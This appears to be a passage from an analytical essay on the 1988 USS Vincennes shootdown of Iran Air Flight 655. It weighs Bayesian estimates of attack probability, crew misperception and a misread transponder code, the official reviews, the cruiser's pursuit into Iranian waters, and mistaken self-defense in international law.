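| Steady climb at an airliner's speed | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Replies only in Mode III | 90% | 30% | 30% |
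| Crew reads Mode II code 1100 | 2% | 50% | 50% |

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, multiplies the number of aircraft in each group by the fraction that would fit the evidence. Of the 50 airliners, 50 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36 would both stay silent and fly toward the ship. So would about 4 of the 35 patrols and 12 of the 15 attackers. That leaves 12 attackers among 52 aircraft, or 23 percent. Each further piece of evidence reduces the groups in the same way.

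The last two columns compare the expected deaths from firing with those from holding fire, assuming 290 people aboard an airliner and two aboard a fighter on patrol. One column assumes an attacker would kill 37 sailors, and the other assumes 400.

| Evidence so far | Airliner | Patrol | Attack | If 37 at risk | If 400 at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 35% | 15% | Hold | Hold |
| Silence and course | 69% | 8% | 23% | Hold | Hold |
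| Silence, course and climb | 88% | 6% | 7% | Hold | Hold |
| The same, with Mode III only | 96% | 2% | 2% | Hold | Hold |
| The same, but with a Mode II reading instead | 22% | 36% | 42% | Hold | Fire |
| Silence, course, Mode II and a reported descent | 1% | 5% | 94% | Fire | Fire |

With correct evidence, the probability of an attack was about 2 percent. One false Mode II reading raises it to 42 percent, which is enough to favor firing if an attack would kill the whole crew. Expected deaths would then be 65 from firing and 167 from holding fire. If an attack would likely kill closer to 37 people, as on the Stark, a captain should still hold fire, because the expected deaths from holding fire would be only about 15.

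The last row adds the false reports of a descent, assuming that a crew would report one for 5 percent of airliners, 10 percent of patrols and 60 percent of attackers. With those reports included, the calculation clearly favors firing at either level of loss. But the 94 percent is too high, because multiplying treats the two reports as independent, and the man who reported the descent already believed he was watching an F-14.

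The probability of attack depends heavily on the 2 percent in the Mode II row, which is the chance that a crew will mistakenly attribute a military reply to an airliner. That mistake was easier to make so close to a military airfield because the operator had to move the range gate by hand. If the chance is 10 percent, the probability of attack after the reading is only 22 percent, and a captain should hold fire even with 400 lives at risk.

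A second query, like the one that brought the tactical information coordinator only a Mode III reply, changes the estimate even more. If nine in ten airliners would reply only in Mode III, but just one in ten fighters that had just replied in Mode II would do so, the chance of an attack drops from 42 percent to 15 percent.

Crowe denied that the Mode II error was critical. He argued that an attacker might copy a civil reply or send none, so learning that there was no Mode II reply would have meant little. He was right that the lack of a Mode II reply could not rule out an attack. But if every attacker were as likely as an airliner to send only Mode III, the correct evidence would still put the probability of an attack at about 7 percent. The apparent military code raised that estimate, and Crowe's argument does not account for its effect.

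### Objections

A captain does not calculate probabilities while his ship is heeling over and his gun is jammed, but the people who write his orders have months to do so. *Shoot, Don't Shoot* (Maclean, 2017), a training text for the Australian air force that uses the Vincennes as a case, treats such decisions as something to work out in advance. In the foreword, Charles Vandepeer argues that the time to reduce the risk of catastrophe is long before the last minutes or seconds.

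Rule-writers can also see how often a rule will apply, which a captain cannot. At 1,000 flights a week, a practice that destroys one airliner in every 50,000 flights will destroy about one a year. Rule-writers can turn these calculations into instructions simple enough to follow under fire. Near an airfield that airliners use, for instance, a crew might accept a Mode II reading only if a second query repeats it, and someone might be assigned to track late departures. Fogarty recommended something similar, a fleet-wide matrix for identifying aircraft in crowded airspace.

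A more troubling objection is that no one could have known the probabilities. Several of the inputs above are guesses, and an enemy who learns the rule can change his behavior to exploit it. But the calculation can be informative without exact inputs. Given the illustrative figures for the correct evidence, a captain with 400 lives at risk should fire only if, before seeing that evidence, he thought an attacker at least about nine times as likely as an airliner. Someone can reject the even starting odds and still find nine to one far-fetched. A captain who fires without estimating the chance of attack is still acting as though it exceeds some threshold.

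An attacking aircraft also cannot imitate an airliner in every respect. An F-14 carrying bombs could copy an airliner's transponder code, but it could not expect to bomb the ship very accurately while climbing past it at 13,000 feet.

Others object that Rogers's evidence was too weak to support any calculation, since silence and a direct course reveal so little. They are largely right about those two signs. In the table, silence and course together barely change the odds between an attacker and an airliner. They do make a patrol less likely, because some Iranian military crews answered or turned away, as the patrol plane's crew did that same morning. A ship's crew that had already ruled out an airliner would therefore see silence and a direct course as strong evidence of an attack.

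Altitude and the transponder could distinguish an airliner from an attacker much better. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft had no hostile intent. Even a rough version of these calculations would have given a rule-writer good reason to require a captain's staff to read the altitude before he fired.

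## Why the crew saw an attacking fighter

The consoles on Vincennes displayed a rising altitude until the missiles hit, but several crew members believed the aircraft was descending. The Navy psychiatrist and physiologist whom Fogarty called in suggested that the crew had distorted the data to fit an attack they already expected.

### What the medical officers meant

The medical officers called this scenario fulfillment. In a passage General Crist quotes in the U.S. Department of Defense report, they wrote that "the mind may reject incongruent data" and misperceive things in ways that keep its picture consistent. They applied the idea to the tactical information coordinator, the petty officer who called out the aircraft's range and altitude. He had no doubt that it was an Iranian F-14 heading for the ship and ignoring warnings. An attacking fighter might well dive, so on this theory he reported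 a descent even though his own console showed a climb. The medical officers thought fatigue, stress and the tension of combat had contributed to the error.

Fogarty adopted the idea cautiously, writing that stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". People often confuse these failures with each other and with ordinary mistakes.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Possible example aboard Vincennes |
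|---|---|---|
| Scenario fulfillment | Someone perceives or reports what he expects, though the data show something else | The coordinator called out a descent during a climb |
| Confirmation bias | Someone reads the data correctly but favors whatever supports his belief | The air warfare adviser counted the signals compartment's failure to contradict the F-14 label as support for it |
| Task fixation | Someone attends to one job and misses the rest | Rogers kept his attention and his console on the gunboats |
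| Plain misreading | Someone picks up the wrong figure, whatever he expects | The coordinator may have read out range instead of altitude |

A second look at the console would probably correct a plain misreading, but it might not help someone experiencing scenario fulfillment, who could misperceive the figure again. He would need a colleague to check the console, ideally one who had not already heard that the aircraft was an F-14.

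### A story the crew had rehearsed

Intelligence warnings had prepared the crew for small boats, F-14s and suicide pilots, and they had trained against much the same threats. In February 1988 an exercise simulated escorting a tanker through the Gulf, with drills against Silkworm missiles, terrorist aircraft, terrorist small boats and swimmers. A fleet exercise in April added mass air strikes on ships, more Silkworm attacks and fast patrol boats, but the Navy pulled Vincennes out early. Off the Philippines in May, the crew fired two missiles successfully and practiced against fast boats by day and night. Just before entering the Gulf, they practiced defending against air strikes and Silkworm attacks again with a carrier group.

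Iran could have mounted most of these attacks, so the drills were sensible. But Fogarty's findings do not describe any exercise in which the crew's main task was to recognize an airliner and leave it alone. The three exercises on the rules of engagement may have included cases where the crew should hold fire, but he gives no details. Off the Philippines, the crew picked out 17 attackers while civil aircraft were flying nearby, but they could rely on the coded Mode IV reply to do so.

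Drills like these can mislead a crew in the same way as the log of radio challenges. If nearly every approaching aircraft in training is an attacker, a crew may expect attackers far more often than they occur at sea. The ship's early departure probably made this a little worse, because the ship missed two more exercises designed for the Gulf, at ranges in California and Hawaii. It is unclear whether either exercise included simulated airliners.

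Fogarty recommended that crews who had to fight among airliners should "train to that environment". He proposed that some of the target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, use suitable transponder codes, and stay close to simulated enemies. Aircraft playing the enemy could also imitate airliners. A crew that had once destroyed a drone posing as an airliner would have had a vivid alternative to the explanation that an approaching aircraft was attacking.

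He also wanted crews to prepare for military aircraft that used airliners as cover and for airliners on suicide missions. The benefit of his proposal would depend on the share of these cases in the training, because too many would teach a crew that an aircraft behaving like an airliner is probably an attacker in disguise.

In *Why did the Navy shoot down 290 civilians?*, Shuger, a former naval officer who had served in the Gulf, blamed poor planning. The crew had put no airline schedules on the status boards or in the computers, he complained, so a crew member had to search the fine print of the *Official Airline Guide* after the aircraft appeared. If Shuger was right, the crew could have failed to recognize the airliner without distorting any information, because they had no quick way to check whether it was one.

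Fogarty's findings are more favorable to the crew. He found that flight schedules were available in the combat information center and that Rogers, the adviser and others reviewed them regularly. But printed departure times would not have told them which flights were running late, so Shuger's complaint about preparation still has merit.

The delay also made the takeoff look like part of the battle. Gene Rochlin, who studied how organizations run hazardous technology, thought the delay had decided whether the people aboard lived or died. He put the delay at 18 minutes, though the times in Fogarty's report give 27. If Flight 655 had left on time, it would have been at or near Dubai when Vincennes opened fire. Instead it took off four minutes later, and the crew knew that Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield during the battle on 18 April.

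### How one label spread

The identification supervisor's report of a military reply, Mode II code 1100, turned a suspicion into what Crist called a "positive, authoritative identification". Crist wrote that the coordinator and the adviser were convinced from then on, although the reply never reappeared. The F-14 tag on the large screen did not show where it had come from or how sure anyone was.

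Some of the crew seemed to confirm the supervisor's reading of code 1100. An air controller said he had seen it on his own console, along with a Mode III code of 6675. The airliner's Mode III code was actually 6760, and the supervisor had also reported it as 6675. Two men were unlikely to make the same mistake independently, so one probably got the number from the other, either during the engagement or in conversation afterwards. If so, the controller's memory of code 1100 is weak support for the supervisor's.

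The F-14 label encouraged the crew to read ambiguous evidence as signs of an attack. The adviser, for example, thought the Iranian patrol plane had turned toward the ship to help an attacker. But some of the crew still had doubts. Rogers held fire at 20 miles because the absence of radar emissions troubled him, and one officer called "possible COMAIR" after the F-14 report. That officer was Lieutenant William Montford, according to an account the U.S. Naval Institute published five years after the shootdown. Montford testified that he had never seen any sign of a descent.

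Montford had heard the same alarming reports as the others and felt the same violent turn, so stress and expectation did not affect everyone alike. His job may have helped, because he was recording events and had no console to operate, which left him freer to watch a figure change.

The coordinator feared that the officers would forget the aircraft while they fought the boats, so he told them about it in "every open spot" on the internal circuit, and by the end he was shouting. Crist took this as a sign of mental agitation, but it was also a reasonable response to distracted superiors. However, someone struggling to be heard has a reason to stress whatever is most alarming, and Fogarty wrote that everyone accepted the coordinator's reports.

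The adviser could have stopped the error by looking at the console in front of him. He explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He knew the men reporting to him and thought them reliable, and the altitudes they passed on had been correct until the last minute. Crist thought the increasingly hysterical tone of the reports should have worried the adviser, and concluded that he had relied on one or two petty officers and on his own preconceptions about the threat. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the Pentagon likewise faulted an officer for not adequately verifying what he passed to the captain.

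The adviser's failure was separate from the coordinator's, because he could pass on a false report by trusting it, without misperceiving anything himself.

Some retellings do not distinguish the two men from their captain. In a book extract that appeared as Utne Reader's *How Missed Details Led to the USS Vincennes Incident*, the psychologist Viki McCabe attributes the belief that the jet was descending to a theory the captain had created in his own mind. Rogers did have a theory, but he seldom read his console, and he heard about the descent from his crew. McCabe recommends observing the display more closely, a task Rogers had left to them.

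### Misperceived, misread or misremembered

Recordings of the radio warnings suggest that the F-14 label did not distort the crew's readings from the start. After the supervisor's report, operators broadcast altitudes of 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, all about right, and in two of these warnings they addressed an Iranian fighter. So for at least two minutes, people who thought they were watching an F-14 could still see that it was climbing.

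Fogarty's opinions are hard to reconcile. He thought the coordinator began distorting the data after the Mode II report at 06:50, but he also found that the altitudes on the internal circuit were correct until about 06:53:45. Believing that the aircraft was an F-14 was evidently not enough to produce false reports of a descent, so something else must have changed in the final minute. Perhaps the stress became too great, the crew became more convinced that the aircraft was attacking as it came closer, or the coordinator simply made a mistake.

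Fogarty suggested that the coordinator confused range with altitude, and the figures make this more plausible. At a range of 12 miles the aircraft was at 12,370 feet, so the range in miles and the altitude in thousands of feet were almost the same number. If the coordinator switched from altitude to range at that moment, listeners would have noticed no jump before the figures began to fall.

His testimony closely fits this. He remembered an altitude of 11,000 feet from 15 miles to 11 miles, and 10,000 feet at 10 miles. At 11 and 10 miles, the altitude he remembered, in thousands of feet, matches the range in miles instead of the true altitude.

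Mistaking ranges for altitudes explains the coordinator's own memories better than it explains what Rogers heard before firing. Rogers turned the key when the aircraft was just under 12 miles away. If the coordinator first reported a descent at 11 miles, as he testified, he was too late to influence the decision. Admiral Crowe put the first report earlier, between 15 and 12 miles. A listener who mistook ranges for altitudes over that stretch would have heard of an aircraft at 14,000 and then 13,000 feet, but Fogarty's timeline does not record anyone aboard Vincennes remembering those figures.

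Some of the evidence that the crew misperceived the data at the time may instead show that they misremembered it afterward. The operator who gave the warnings on the military frequency told investigators that the aircraft had reached 12,000 feet at 25 miles and then begun to descend, but in his recorded warning from about that time he gave its altitude as 9,000 feet. He also thought the speeds in his warnings had been about 100 knots lower than those given on the civil frequency, but the recordings show almost identical speeds. He had evidently read the figures correctly and misremembered them later.

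Investigators began their interviews three days after the shootdown, when the crew knew what they had hit and had been able to talk about it. Scenario fulfillment can affect memory as well as perception, because people tend to remember events in a way that makes sense of what they did. Such a distortion of memory would still be unconscious, but it would have happened after the shot and so could not have caused it. Without a recording of the internal circuit, nobody can say how much of the descent the crew reported at the time and how much they reconstructed afterward.

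### The other track 4474

A rival explanation is that the descending aircraft was real but somewhere else. This explanation depends on the reuse of track number 4474, which Vincennes first gave the airliner. The coordinator recalled noticing that the airliner's number had changed to 4131 when the airliner was still more than 30 miles away. At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS Manchester transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman.

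Rogers later identified this aircraft as an American A-6 that the destroyer USS Spruance had entered into the system. By his account, when he asked about 4474, he got an answer about the A-6, which was descending.

Fogarty found that no "track crossover", his term for the data link giving two aircraft the same number, had occurred. His finding does not cover the explanation given by Rogers and his later supporters, that somebody mistakenly used a number the computers had already reassigned.

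The tapes partly support them. The operator who selected 4474 for five seconds at 06:52 was one of those who had followed the airliner under that number at takeoff, so he could easily have typed the old number from memory. The distant aircraft's speed was also close to what the crew reported that evening, though its altitude was about 4,000 feet higher than they reported.

But an operator who selected the track would also have seen that the aircraft was friendly and 110 miles to the southeast, while the supposed F-14 was approaching from the north at well under 30 miles. A five-second look would have given him little chance to see the altitude change. The system dropped the track 40 seconds later, by about 06:53:45, just when the altitude reports on the circuit are supposed to have gone wrong. People might have remembered one mistaken answer, but nobody could have read a series of falling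 altitudes from that track during the final approach.

The U.S. Naval Institute article also objects that the second 4474 could not have caused Rogers's original decision to fire. Rogers had already announced that he would fire before the aircraft reached 20 miles, and by his own account the second 4474 appeared only at about that point. That is correct, but he then held fire and had to decide again about a minute later, so the second 4474 could still have influenced the shot.

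Dotterway's 1992 thesis is the most systematic defense of the hypothesis. She plotted the altitudes, speeds and ranges in the ship's data against those the witnesses remembered, and used regression and correlation to look for patterns. She concluded that the results supported Rogers on both the track number and the second aircraft. She thought Fogarty had overestimated the importance of stress.

Statistics can do little to settle this question. Witnesses who remember similar altitudes may have heard about the same second aircraft, or they may have picked up the same mistake from one another. At least one remembered figure, 7,800 feet, came from the airliner's fall after the missiles struck. Dotterway also relied on interviews with Rogers, who had a strong interest in the answer.

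Dotterway's analysis of causes is more persuasive. She traced the sequence of events, examined how the crew's tasks, organization and technology affected each other, and applied ideas from cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. Negative feedback corrects a deviation, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a warm room. She argued that Vincennes lacked effective negative feedback, which allowed the crew to confuse two aircraft.

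This diagnosis holds even if there was no confusion over 4474. The coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only a civil-type reply, but the F-14 label stayed. Montford suggested it was an airliner and got a raised hand in reply. In each case someone produced a correction, but nobody had the job of making sure it changed the picture. By contrast, as the coordinator grew more worried, he reported more often and more loudly, which added to the alarm in the room.

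### Was the story reasonable?

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions under pressure, takes a more sympathetic view of the crew in *Sources of Power* (1998). He argues that such people rarely calculate probabilities. They try to build a story that explains what they have seen, and they reject it if it requires too many strained assumptions. In this view, the crew settled on a fighter because that story seemed more plausible than the alternative.

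To believe the aircraft was an airliner, the crew had to suppose that its pilot had taken off into a gun battle, at a time when the schedule listed no flight, and was ignoring repeated warnings. They also had to explain the Mode II reply, which indicated a military aircraft. A fighter pilot, by contrast, might stay silent, turn his radar off, use a civil code and climb before attacking. Both explanations had weak points, but the false military reply made the airliner much harder to accept. The error came from the information the crew had as well as from how they used it.

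Klein's approach explains the reported descent less well. A climb was compatible with an F-14, so the crew did not need a descent to maintain their story. They also mostly failed to ask what evidence would disprove that story, a test that story-building suggests. The second transponder query was such a test, but the coordinator reported an F-14 anyway.

The Vincennes crew decided that the aircraft was a fighter and that it was attacking. Reasonable grounds for believing it was a fighter do not establish that it was attacking, as events aboard the frigate Sides show.

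### The same aircraft seen from Sides

Commander David Carlson, the captain of Sides, also thought the aircraft was an F-14, because Vincennes had labeled it as one, but he judged that it was no threat. In the U.S. Naval Institute article, he describes seeing it on the console at about 3,000 feet and 350 knots. He asked whether it was emitting radar signals and learned that it was not. He then had his crew aim a fire control radar at it, because Iranian military aircraft usually turned for home when Sides did this. The aircraft flew on, and when he looked again it was higher and faster.

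Carlson gave his tactical action officer several reasons for his judgment. The aircraft was slow, climbing, giving off no radar signals, and well within range of Sides's missiles. Carlson also knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship.

By the time of this interview, Carlson was publicly criticizing what he saw as Rogers's aggressiveness, so his earlier account is worth comparing. In 1988 he told Fogarty that he had considered how far the aircraft would pass from Sides, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and the lack of radar signals or precedent. He gave largely the same reasons in the interview. He put more emphasis there on the climb, which had become the best-known fact about the case, but Fogarty had also recorded that Carlson noticed an altitude of 11,000 feet.

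Carlson's judgment shows that the F-14 label did not have to lead to a finding of attack. But Rogers had a harder problem in several respects:

- The aircraft was flying almost directly toward Vincennes, while it was on course to pass Sides at a distance.
- Rogers was in a gun battle with a jammed gun and a ship in a hard turn. Carlson had sent his crew to battle stations but was not fighting anyone.
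- Carlson had no Mode II reading on his own displays and nobody aboard Sides was reporting a descent.
- If Carlson was wrong, the first missile would probably hit someone else's ship.

The last two differences matter most. Carlson had better information and could more easily stay calm. Rogers's own consoles could have given him the same altitude, but he had no control over where the aircraft was heading.

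Crew members on Sides, which was not in the gun battle, also made large errors. Their tactical action officer remembered the aircraft at about 10,000 feet soon after takeoff, when it was at about 2,500. Operators gave its transponder code as 6700, 6707 or 6710. But the witnesses from Sides who described the aircraft's movement remembered a climb, while many on Vincennes remembered a descent. Purely random errors would not be expected to favor descent, the direction that fitted an attack. The contrast is some of the better evidence for scenario fulfillment, though the men on Vincennes had also heard one another's reports.

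The operators on Sides did better than their captain at recognizing the airliner. Any code in the 6700 series suggested a commercial flight to them, so they did not need the exact number. Crews in the Gulf learned such codes mainly from notes passed down by earlier arrivals, so their ability to recognize them could depend on which notes they had received.

It is unclear when these operators became certain. Two of them told Fogarty they had identified the regular airline flight when it was at about 7,000 feet, which would have been roughly three minutes before the missiles were launched. Carlson said he later learned that they had worked it out at virtually the moment Vincennes fired. If the operators remembered correctly, they identified the flight in time but the information failed to reach their captain, even though Sides was not in a battle.

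Carlson also became less confident at the critical moment. When he heard Rogers announce that he would fire, he went through his reasons again and still could not see a threat. But Vincennes had Aegis and an intelligence team aboard, so he thought, "He must know something I don't know," and deferred to Rogers, whose crew was relying on a false reading.

Carlson accepted some responsibility for this. He said that if he had questioned the F-14 label aloud and pressed for a new evaluation, his operators might have spoken up, and he might then have told Rogers that the contact looked like an airliner.

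### Stress, screens and the reputation of Aegis

In October 1988, psychologists testified about the case before the House Armed Services Committee on behalf of the American Psychological Association. Squires (1988), a medical writer for the *Washington Post*, described their concern about "glass cockpit" syndrome, named for the glass screens of modern control rooms. They warned that too much technical information, poor communication within a crew and outside stress can together cause serious errors of judgment among both naval crews and airline pilots.

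The psychologists' explanation differs from Fogarty's mainly in emphasis. Fogarty's explanation, scenario fulfillment, describes what may have happened in the coordinator's mind. The psychologists' testimony drew attention to the conditions in which he and everyone else worked, which any replacement would also have faced. Fogarty did recognize the problem of stress and recommended further research on it, but he found that the Aegis system had performed excellently.

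Some people in Washington distrusted that verdict. When findings blaming the operators leaked in August 1988, Time magazine reported suspicions that the leak was meant to protect Aegis, which the Navy's carrier groups relied on for defense. Critics said the Navy had never tested the system adequately and that it was better suited to the open ocean than to the crowded Gulf.

The Navy had a motive to blame people rather than equipment, but the airliner's transponder and the crew of USS Sides both supported Aegis's record of a climb. However, the console showed only the current altitude, so an operator had to remember an earlier reading to know whether the aircraft was rising or falling. Someone who wrongly remembered 12,000 feet and then correctly read 10,000 would conclude that it was descending.

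Crowe visited a mock-up of the Aegis control room with the Secretary of Defense while reviewing the case. He left thinking that the captain needed a better way to separate crucial information from the rest, and recommended that the Navy look into displaying "ascending" or "descending" beside a contact on the large screens.

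## Whether the mistake was reasonable, and who answers for it

The senior officers who reviewed the shootdown accepted that the crew had given Rogers false information, and all of them cleared him. They disagreed about whether it changed the outcome, and his defense depends heavily on the answer.

### The argument for the captain

Fogarty concluded that Rogers "acted in a prudent manner", given the information he used, the little time he had and his personal belief that his ship and Montgomery were in danger. General Crist agreed that the decision was correct on the facts available to Rogers. Admiral Crowe, endorsing the U.S. Department of Defense report, wrote that given what was in Rogers's mind, "there was no other prudent or responsible course." Their shared reasoning runs roughly like this:

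1. A fair judge asks what the captain knew at the time, and ignores what analysts later found on the tapes.
2. He had to rely on his crew, because nobody can check every report in a battle.
3. His crew told him that an Iranian F-14 was descending toward the ship and ignoring warnings.
4. A captain who believes that, with less than a minute left, should fire.

The first step is right about blame, except that a false belief excuses someone only if he took reasonable care in forming it. Fogarty partly addressed this by noting that the gunboats left Rogers very little time to check what he heard.

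Crowe called reliance on the team "an absolute necessity". That is a better defense of Rogers than of his air warfare adviser, who could have read the altitude himself. Rogers may also have made his own check. David Evans's 1993 case study for the U.S. Naval Institute cites Rogers's memoir, *Storm Center*, in which Rogers wrote that he asked the crew to verify the military transponder code just before he authorized firing, and that someone reaffirmed it. The ship's computers held only the airliner's civil-type code, so if Rogers remembered the exchange correctly, he received a false answer to a good question.

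So the defense of Rogers is fairly strong, at least for the final minutes. But Fogarty also found no negligent or culpable conduct by any Navy personnel, which the four steps cannot establish. They excuse Rogers because other people misinformed him. Clearing those people takes a separate argument, and the reviewers disagreed about whether they should be cleared.

| Reviewer | Did the errors matter? | Who was at fault? |
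|---|---|---|
| Fogarty, 28 July | Rogers might not have fired on the ship's own data alone | Nobody in the Navy. Iran shares responsibility |
| Crist, 5 August | The last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal" | The air warfare adviser, who should receive a letter of censure |
| Crowe, 18 August | No | Nobody aboard. Iran bears the principal responsibility |

### If the errors did not matter

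Crowe told reporters that the mistakes were not crucial individually. "Even cumulatively, they do not change the picture in a decisive way," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times. In his endorsement, he attributed the decision to other problems that Rogers "could not control or discount". He said there were six but listed seven: the gun battle, the aircraft's takeoff from a military airfield, its course toward the ship, its lack of telling electronic emissions, the unanswered warnings, the shortage of time, and Rogers's right to suspect a link with the boats until someone disproved it.

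Every item on that list would have been true of Flight 655 even if no one had made a mistake. If those circumstances were enough to justify firing, a crew that had read the altitude correctly and seen only a civil transponder reply would also have been right to fire. It would have been right to fire on any airliner that took off from Bandar Abbas toward the ship during the battle, at an ordinary altitude for the short flight to Dubai, if the pilots did not hear the warnings and so neither answered nor turned away.

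On this reading, the self-defense authority worked as written, and its terms were at fault. That makes it very hard to defend Fogarty's recommendation, which Crowe approved, to leave the rules of engagement unchanged. If a careful captain following the rules would destroy an airliner on its normal route, either the rules need to change or someone has to keep the ship and the airliners apart.

Fogarty came close to stating such a policy openly. He proposed telling Iran that American forces would presume aircraft flying over the Gulf to or from Iran to be harmless only if they stayed above 25,000 feet, except for small aircraft and helicopters that announced themselves by radio. Crist rejected the proposal and wrote that the appropriate parts were already going through ICAO.

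Crowe's claim also weakens the defense it was meant to support. Rogers's excuse is that his crew misled him. If he would have fired anyway, the false reports cannot excuse him, and his decision has to be prudent on the true facts alone. On the illustrative figures used earlier, the chance of an attack given those facts was about 2 percent.

There are several reasons to doubt the claim itself. Rogers held fire at 20 miles, when he was already in a gun battle and the aircraft was closing, silent and wrongly labeled an F-14. Less gave the F-14 identification as a reason for agreeing to the shot. Crowe himself wanted officers to confirm reports that "change conditions just as the Captain is approaching the firing point", which would serve little purpose if such reports could not affect the decision.

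In Crowe's favor, Rogers had announced that he intended to fire before anyone reported a descent, and by the end he thought the aircraft would soon be too close to engage. He might well have fired without the report of a descent. But what he might have done under pressure does not show that firing on the remaining evidence would have been justified.

### If the errors did matter

If Crist was instead right and the report of a descent tipped the decision, then a choice the rules had assigned to the captain's judgment depended largely on an unchecked statement by a petty officer. The ship's standing orders restricted who could release weapons but put no comparable control on the reports that could lead Rogers to release them, so someone with no authority to fire could, without meaning to, largely determine whether the ship fired.

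This makes the grant of authority look incomplete, though not necessarily too broad. Letting a captain act on his own assessment may be sensible if someone has a duty to check the few reports that could reverse it. It also means that somebody failed to do something he could have done. Crist thought it was the adviser. It could also have been Rogers, who rearranged the watch, or the superiors who sent the ship into crowded airspace without realistic practice at recognizing airliners.

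The default label and the setting may have made it fairly likely that the Vincennes would fire, and the false reports may have made it much more likely. The people who wrote the guidance and the people who passed on the reports would then share responsibility.

### Whether the ship helped to create the danger

The official reviews focused on the minutes after the airliner took off, but other officers asked why the cruiser was there in the first place and why it was in a gun battle.

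Carlson, the captain of Sides, raised the question publicly in *Proceedings* in September 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* quotes him as writing that an atmosphere of restraint was not the cruiser's "long suit". He guessed that the crew felt a need to prove Aegis in the Gulf. He believed Vincennes started the fight in response to what may have been only warning shots from boats whose crews felt threatened by its helicopter. Stars and Stripes' *Vincennes probably sought encounter, officer contends* (1989) reported the charge to American forces in Europe.

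Evans added evidence of earlier friction. On 2 June, during Vincennes's first patrol, an Iranian frigate was lawfully searching a merchant ship when Rogers took control of Sides and ordered it to fall in behind the frigate. Captain Robert Hattan, Carlson's predecessor in command of Sides, protested that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters in Bahrain released Sides and told Vincennes to back off and watch. In his memoir, Rogers presented himself as the cautious one and misdated the episode to 14 June, as he later acknowledged.

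For 3 July, Evans assembled a sequence from the investigation report, the ship's data, a Navy video and Crowe's later testimony to Congress:

| Ship's time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9:16 | Vincennes begins its pursuit, with the boats at least seven miles away |
| 9:39 | Rogers asks permission to fire and describes boats as closing |
| About 9:40 | Vincennes and Montgomery cross into Iranian waters |
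| 9:41 | Headquarters grants permission |
| 9:42 | Boats turn toward the American ships |
| 9:43 | Vincennes opens fire |

If these times are right, the boats turned only after Rogers had permission to shoot at them. His earlier report that they were closing could still have been literally accurate, because a cruiser heading toward slow or drifting boats at full speed shortens the distance on its own. The video shows the crew of one boat relaxing on deck as the cruiser passed. Other boats returned fire about 45 seconds after the cruiser's first rounds, and their shots fell hundreds of yards short.

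The helicopter's role is also disputed. It had orders to stay at least four miles from the boats. The pilot admitted under oath that he had flown within two or three miles of them, but denied it in a 1992 letter to *Newsweek*.

That letter answered a July 1992 cover story, "Sea of Lies", in which *Newsweek* accused the government of covering up what had happened. Crowe angrily denied it. *Time*'s *Sailing The Sea of Lies* reported that he had already refuted one of *Newsweek*'s major claims, about Iranian vessels that the United States had supposedly seized in a secret war. He told the House Armed Services Committee on 21 July that the evidence was slim and the charge of a cover-up "patently false".

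But Crowe conceded at the same hearing that the ship's tapes showed it entering Iranian waters. He argued that it had a right of innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to travel peacefully through a country's territorial sea. Evans objected that Rogers "wasn't passing anywhere", and a ship that is chasing and shelling gunboats is hard to describe as passing peacefully.

Rogers rejected the whole account. "We weren't leaning on our toes trying to create a problem," he told Evans. He said he had gone north to bring his helicopter back under the protection of the ship's missiles, and told another reporter that he lost contact with it beyond 15 miles. The two explanations are compatible, but Evans pointed out that the missiles already covered the helicopter where it was, and that it could fly away from danger three times as fast as the ship could approach. Rogers was also wrong to maintain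 that "at no time were we in Iranian territorial waters". Crowe said the tapes gave the time of the crossing to the second, and ICAO's investigators also placed the ship well inside those waters.

The Navy's own later history, by Cox, largely supports the critics. Cox writes that Rogers had already moved 50 miles from his assigned station that morning before the destroyer squadron's commander countermanded the move. Rogers turned back toward the strait at top speed after the helicopter reported fire, which Cox describes as ten rounds ahead of the aircraft, probably a warning. Cox says the crossing violated standing orders, and that Less did not know about it when he approved the attack on the boats. The rules allowed pursuit of attackers who were still an imminent threat, so whether the crossing was permissible depends on how threatening the boats were.

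In the cruiser's defense, the boats had been harassing merchant ships and had fired near an American helicopter, and some of them turned toward the cruiser before it opened fire. Carlson also had his own part in the events to account for, but the sequence of times does not depend on his word. That sequence fits poorly with Vice President George Bush's statement to the UN Security Council that Iranian vessels had attacked Vincennes when it came to the aid of a neutral ship.

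None of this shows that Rogers judged the aircraft badly, since a captain can blunder into an emergency and then respond to it sensibly. But it weakens Crowe's statement that Rogers could not control the problems he faced. The gun battle, the airliner's course toward the ship and the shortage of time all came partly from Rogers's decision to take the cruiser north, close to a busy airfield and almost beneath an airline route. If a review begins with the airliner's takeoff, it leaves out that decision, and the problems look like bad luck.

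### Mistaken self-defense in law

Under international law, a state may use force in self-defense if it is necessary to stop an armed attack and proportionate to it. Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to self-defense when an armed attack "occurs", but many governments and lawyers also accept self-defense against an imminent attack. They usually cite American diplomatic letters about the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. Under the standard in those letters, the need for self-defense must be so urgent that it leaves no choice of means and no time to deliberate.

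A climbing airliner could not meet that test, although an F-14 diving on Vincennes could have. Rogers's shot was therefore lawful self-defense only if a mistaken belief in an attack can substitute for an actual attack.

Under criminal law in many countries, a person can claim self-defense on the basis of a mistaken belief if the belief was honest and reasonable. Nobody has produced good evidence that Rogers's belief was dishonest, so the argument about him concerns whether it was reasonable. The law is less settled for states. Some lawyers would apply the same test to a government. Others hold that a state that attacks a harmless aircraft has broken the law, however understandable the error, and owes reparation even if no individual deserves punishment.

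The difference matters here because the United States acted through the ship's whole crew. Rogers did not know that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civil-type code, but his ship's equipment displayed both facts, and members of his crew had noticed each of them. A court could find that Rogers's mistake was reasonable given the information that reached him, but that the United States' mistake was not, because the correct information was aboard the ship.

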